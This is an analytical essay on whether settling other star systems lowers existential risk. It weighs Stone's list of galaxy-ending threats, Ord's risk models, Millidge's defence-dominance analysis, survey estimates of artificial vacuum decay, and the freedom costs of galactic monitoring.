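Thorstad doubts that settling space would reduce existential risk enough to end the time of perils. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that distance would make war between settlements slow and mostly pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, probably because they have so little to do with each other. A hostile AI system or a dangerous ideology could still spread by radio, but only to people who were listening. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might refuse all contact. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements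 survived. If each of ten settlements had an independent 20 per cent chance of isolating itself successfully, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 89 per cent.

One reader pointed out that a killer probe would work even if nobody was listening. Present-day spacecraft take only about ten years to reach Pluto, and settlements there would be much more fragile than cities on Earth. Settlement may also come too late, because at the 20 per cent risk per century that Thorstad considers, humanity has only a 33 per cent chance of lasting five centuries.

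### More settlements, more ways to fail

Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, replied to Rendall that some weapons could destroy every settlement, however isolated, and that any one settlement might build them. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Stone developed this into a case for delaying interstellar travel. The table gives Stone's guesses about threats that might destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation.

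| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that hunt down life | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
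| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Collisions or other contact with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

If these threats are independent, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one is both possible and fatal. Stone also thinks the list probably contains fewer than half of the real dangers.

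Ord replied that settling more systems does not protect against such threats and creates more opportunities for someone to trigger one. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Even if each system had only a one in a trillion chance per century of destroying the galaxy, the overall risk would be about 10 per cent a century, and the chance of lasting ten centuries would be 37 per cent. Each system's chance would have to be one in 10 trillion to bring the overall risk down to 1 per cent a century.

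Ord built a simple model that combines this with the benefit of having backups. In the model, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone's.

| Settled planets | Risk that all fail separately | Risk that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
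| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

In this model, humanity is safest on six planets, but it is still safer than on Earth alone until it has settled about 105,000. If each planet's chance of destroying everyone were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the safest number would rise only from 6 to 12.

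Ord adds that, in the worst case, settling more systems might bring no expected benefit. Suppose the only danger is that each system has a chance p per century of starting a disaster that destroys them all. Then n systems last about 1/(np) centuries on average. Added up across all n systems, that is 1/p centuries of life, the same total as for a single system. If p is one in a trillion, a single system would last a trillion centuries and 100 billion systems would last ten. Stars burn out long before a trillion centuries, so settlement would still add a great deal, but far less than the number of new worlds suggests.

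These calculations hold only if a galaxy-wide weapon is possible. One reader objected that nobody knows whether it is, and that the chance of catastrophe can't exceed the chance that such a weapon exists. In 2026 Stone put the probability that the threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". If disaster is certain in that case and avoidable otherwise, the chance of long-term survival is 30 to 80 per cent. Long survival would be evidence of safety, but Stone doubts that a civilisation could ever tell a zero risk from a tiny one.

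A commenter called Lukas expected several of the threats to be less serious than Stone did. Lukas argued that an advanced civilisation could watch for self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became powerful, and that a society could lose its values in one star system without ruining the others. The figures for superintelligence and aliens depend on attackers having the advantage in space, which Lukas thought less than 50 per cent likely.

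### War between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away. Each side controls all the energy of its own galaxy and has invented every useful technology that known physics allows. Wiblin (2026) presented the analysis in a video for the organisation 80,000 Hours.

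The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. The target gets no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Millidge supposes that a galaxy could focus 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so the laser would do it in about a millisecond. Millidge says ten microseconds, which doesn't fit these figures.

The laser would also have to be much bigger than Millidge suggests, which makes the attack harder. Millidge calculates that a telescope able to make out a 1-kilometre detail in Andromeda would need to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The same optics apply to focusing a beam, so the laser's aperture would have to be tens of millions of kilometres wide, not thousands. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique, also finds a large error in the optics,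 but says the main conclusion may survive.

The laser's main weakness is that the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars' positions are predictable over that time, but a space habitat that changes its speed by 1 metre per second could end up about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it. An attacker firing a thousand shots a second, each covering a spot 300 kilometres in radius, would take about nine million years to cover every possible position.

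Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light can correct their aim on the way, but the defender could have a long warning. A projectile launched at 90 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99 per cent, the gap is about 25,000 years. If the attacker hides the launch, the defender may not notice the projectile until it enters the defender's galaxy, which could still leave decades or centuries to respond. The defender can then use lasers to blind the projectile and push it off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, a year before impact, makes the projectile miss by about 32,000 kilometres unless it can steer back.

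Invasion fleets are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down. They must carry fuel for braking, and defenders could see their exhaust for thousands of years. Any invaders that survived would then face an enemy with all its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

A defender gets these advantages only if it prepares. Millidge recommends taking the hydrogen out of stars and giving it to billions of habitats that move unpredictably, with sensors and lasers spread throughout the galaxy. This would waste some energy and slow communication, so very large minds that depend on densely packed computers would think more slowly. A civilisation that still lived on planets or around stars could lose almost everything in a surprise attack.

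The defender's advantage is also smaller when the two sides are closer together, which matters because Stone is mainly concerned with settlements inside one galaxy. If the attacker is ten light years away, its information is 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. The search that took nine million years would take about an hour and a quarter. A habitat able to change its speed by a kilometre per second could extend the search to about 140 years. Millidge thinks defenders still have a small advantage at such distances, but this supports the safety of a settled galaxy much less strongly than the result for Andromeda does.

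Millidge excludes wormholes, time travel and anything faster than light, and says that "all bets are off" if any of them is possible. The analysis also leaves out cyberattacks, espionage and alliances, and assumes that the two sides are about equally capable. One of Wiblin's readers pointed out that an attacker with a billion-year head start might overwhelm the defences. Another compared the analysis to early expectations that planes would be stable, like boats in the sky.

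### Can anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Stone's argument does not depend on attackers winning wars. In 2025, Stone wrote that offence would always win at the limits of technology. By 2026, Stone thought that physics probably favours defence in space, but was still worried because dodging lasers and deflecting projectiles would not help against vacuum decay.

In quantum physics, fields fill all of space, and a vacuum is a state in which those fields have settled at a low energy. If a state of even lower energy exists, ours is a "false vacuum", and a large enough bubble of the lower state would grow by itself. Its wall would move at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so no amount of spending on defence would be enough.

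*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that invited 105 researchers to estimate the danger and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the probability that our vacuum is false at 45.6 per cent. Seven answered 70 per cent or more, seven answered 10 per cent or less, and six chose 50 per cent, often because they thought nobody could know. The best current theory of particles predicts a false vacuum, but only if it still holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment.

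The physicists agreed somewhat more about whether unlimited technology could trigger the decay of a false vacuum. Eleven said there was no chance, and five put it at 90 per cent or higher. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but the answers it describes imply at least 25 per cent. Multiplying the higher figure by 45.6 per cent gives roughly a 12 per cent chance that someone could ever trigger the decay. Stone and colleagues warn that some respondents may have given low answers because they feared alarming headlines about particle colliders.

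The five who thought it likely argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this persuasive and used 50 per cent for vacuum decay in the table above. But something can be physically possible even if no one could bring it about. One reply to Stone gave the example of a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

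*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 review of the physics, shows how large the gap could be. The energy needed to start the decay through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, is less than a kilojoule, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. However, somebody would have to bring a huge number of Higgs particles together in a tiny space, in a precisely matched inward-moving wave. Ordinary collisions produce the wrong arrangement and a lot of debris. According to the review, tiny black holes might also start the decay, but probably would not. Making them with existing methods would take an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

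The review puts the chance that our vacuum is false at about 90 per cent, and the chance that an advanced civilisation could make it decay at about 25 per cent. The latter estimate combines a 10 per cent chance from the Higgs field with a 16 per cent chance from unknown effects of quantum gravity, which overlap slightly. The 16 per cent figure is a guess.

Four of the respondents who saw no danger argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would have happened already. Cosmic ray collisions suggest that the next few generations of colliders are safe, but they are evidence only about collisions between two particles. An engineer might bring many particles together at such energies, which has probably never happened naturally, so the universe's survival is poor evidence that doing this would be safe.

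Ord's multiplication also depends on how hard the decay is to trigger. If triggering it takes the resources of a million star systems, a galaxy with 100 billion systems has at most 100,000 groups able to do it. If each has a one in a trillion chance per century of doing so, the total risk is one in 10 million per century instead of 10 per cent.

Even a successful attack might not destroy everything. In the review's model, settlers expanding at almost the speed of light could stay ahead of the bubble, so the most distant galaxies they reached would survive. If they travelled more slowly, the bubble would catch nearly all of them.

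These lower estimates greatly reduce the risk implied by Stone's table. Suppose defenders can beat machines, superintelligence and aliens, and the collapse of one society doesn't spread. Suppose also that vacuum decay gets the survey's 12 per cent and the other physical threats get 1 per cent each, which Stone says would be a more conservative figure for speculative physics. The chance that at least one threat is both possible and fatal then falls from 99.6 per cent to about 16 per cent, with most of the remaining risk coming from vacuum decay.

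### Leaving now or waiting

If someone could build an unstoppable weapon, humanity should delay settlement until it can prevent anyone from building one. If nobody could, early settlement would protect people from disasters on Earth, and the settlements would probably last. Wiblin concludes that whoever reaches a galaxy first is likely to keep it.

Whether to settle other stars now or wait depends on how likely it is that an unstoppable weapon is possible, as an invented example shows. Suppose settlers who leave now survive if no such weapon is possible, and eventually die if one is. Waiting a century to build better governance carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction on Earth. If humanity survives that century and such a weapon is possible, the governance has an even chance of preventing disaster.

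| Chance that an unstoppable weapon is possible | Survival if people settle now | Survival if they wait a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 12% | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 75% | 79% |
| 70% | 30% | 59% |

Waiting is better if the chance of an unstoppable weapon is above about 18 per cent. The survey's figure of roughly 12 per cent favours leaving now, and the review's 25 per cent favours waiting. Neither source is precise enough to settle the matter. A longer wait of a thousand years would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about 79 per cent, assuming the risk on Earth stayed at 10 per cent a century.

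The lasting advantage of defence is also a reason to be careful about who leaves first. One reader of Stone's essay imagined a settlement that practised torture. If defence is strong enough, nobody could stop the settlement by force, so the first settlers' mistakes might be permanent. Wiblin expects the race for territory to take a few million years, so humanity would lose little territory by waiting a century, unless a rival left in the meantime.

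An early launch might be reversible. Stone expects the first ships to be slow enough for later ones to overtake, though the settlers might not welcome whoever caught up with them. Another reader argued that superintelligent AI would arrive before any interstellar civilisation and could govern it from the start. Stone replied that less advanced AI might make interstellar missions possible first. If aliens exist, the case for delay is weaker, because staying at home would not stop them from building the weapon, and a small civilisation would have little influence over them.

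### The price of galactic safety

Stone's first essay called for a governing system that knew every route to disaster, could see anyone attempting one, and had the power to stop them. Stone admitted that these requirements "basically describe God". The 2026 sequel instead argues that disaster becomes inevitable when settlements are powerful, numerous, and independent in their values and actions, so removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger.

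| Proposal | How it would help | Cost to freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each civilisation's resources and create a stronger enforcer | Nobody else could afford the most demanding weapons | The enforcer monitors communications, draws borders and can destroy anyone who expands too far |
| Build monitoring into every settlement's infrastructure | Others would notice dangerous projects early | Nobody could opt out, even if the system deleted everything irrelevant |
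| Have similar AI systems run every settlement | Settlements would act predictably | People could not try very different ways of living |
| Let people live in virtual worlds that machines maintain | Inhabitants could not affect the outside world | They would depend completely on the machines |
| Send only machines to other stars | No independent groups would exist there | Nobody could leave to found a new society |

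A limit on resources would not protect against dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating spacecraft. Stone also considers having civilisations enforce the limit on each other, but a few that rejected it could pool their resources. A central enforcer would be too slow unless it was present everywhere, since a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If it had an independent station in each of 100 billion systems, and each station had a one in a trillion chance per century of causing the disaster it was meant to prevent, the original 10 per cent risk would return.

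Giving every station the same design avoids this multiplication, but a fatal flaw would then affect them all. If the design has a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the galaxy has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it, however many stations there are. Stone's centrally updated AI systems have a similar weakness, because one bad update could reach every settlement.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* objects that this kind of reasoning would also justify repressive control on Earth. The paper replies to Phil Torres, who feared endless wars between settlements, and it dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. This is a good reason to dismiss a giant bomb, but not vacuum decay, which would supply its own energy once it started.

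Stone suggests that much of this control would be unnecessary if advanced civilisations came to agree on basic moral questions. They would only have to agree not to risk everyone's destruction. But with 100 billion settlements, even one exception in a billion would leave 100 willing to take the risk.

How intrusive the monitoring would have to be depends on how large the weapon must be. If it required an accelerator almost as long as the galaxy's radius, neighbours could see it being built without intruding on people's private lives. If a device that fitted inside one star system were enough, inspectors would need access to every system where someone might build it.
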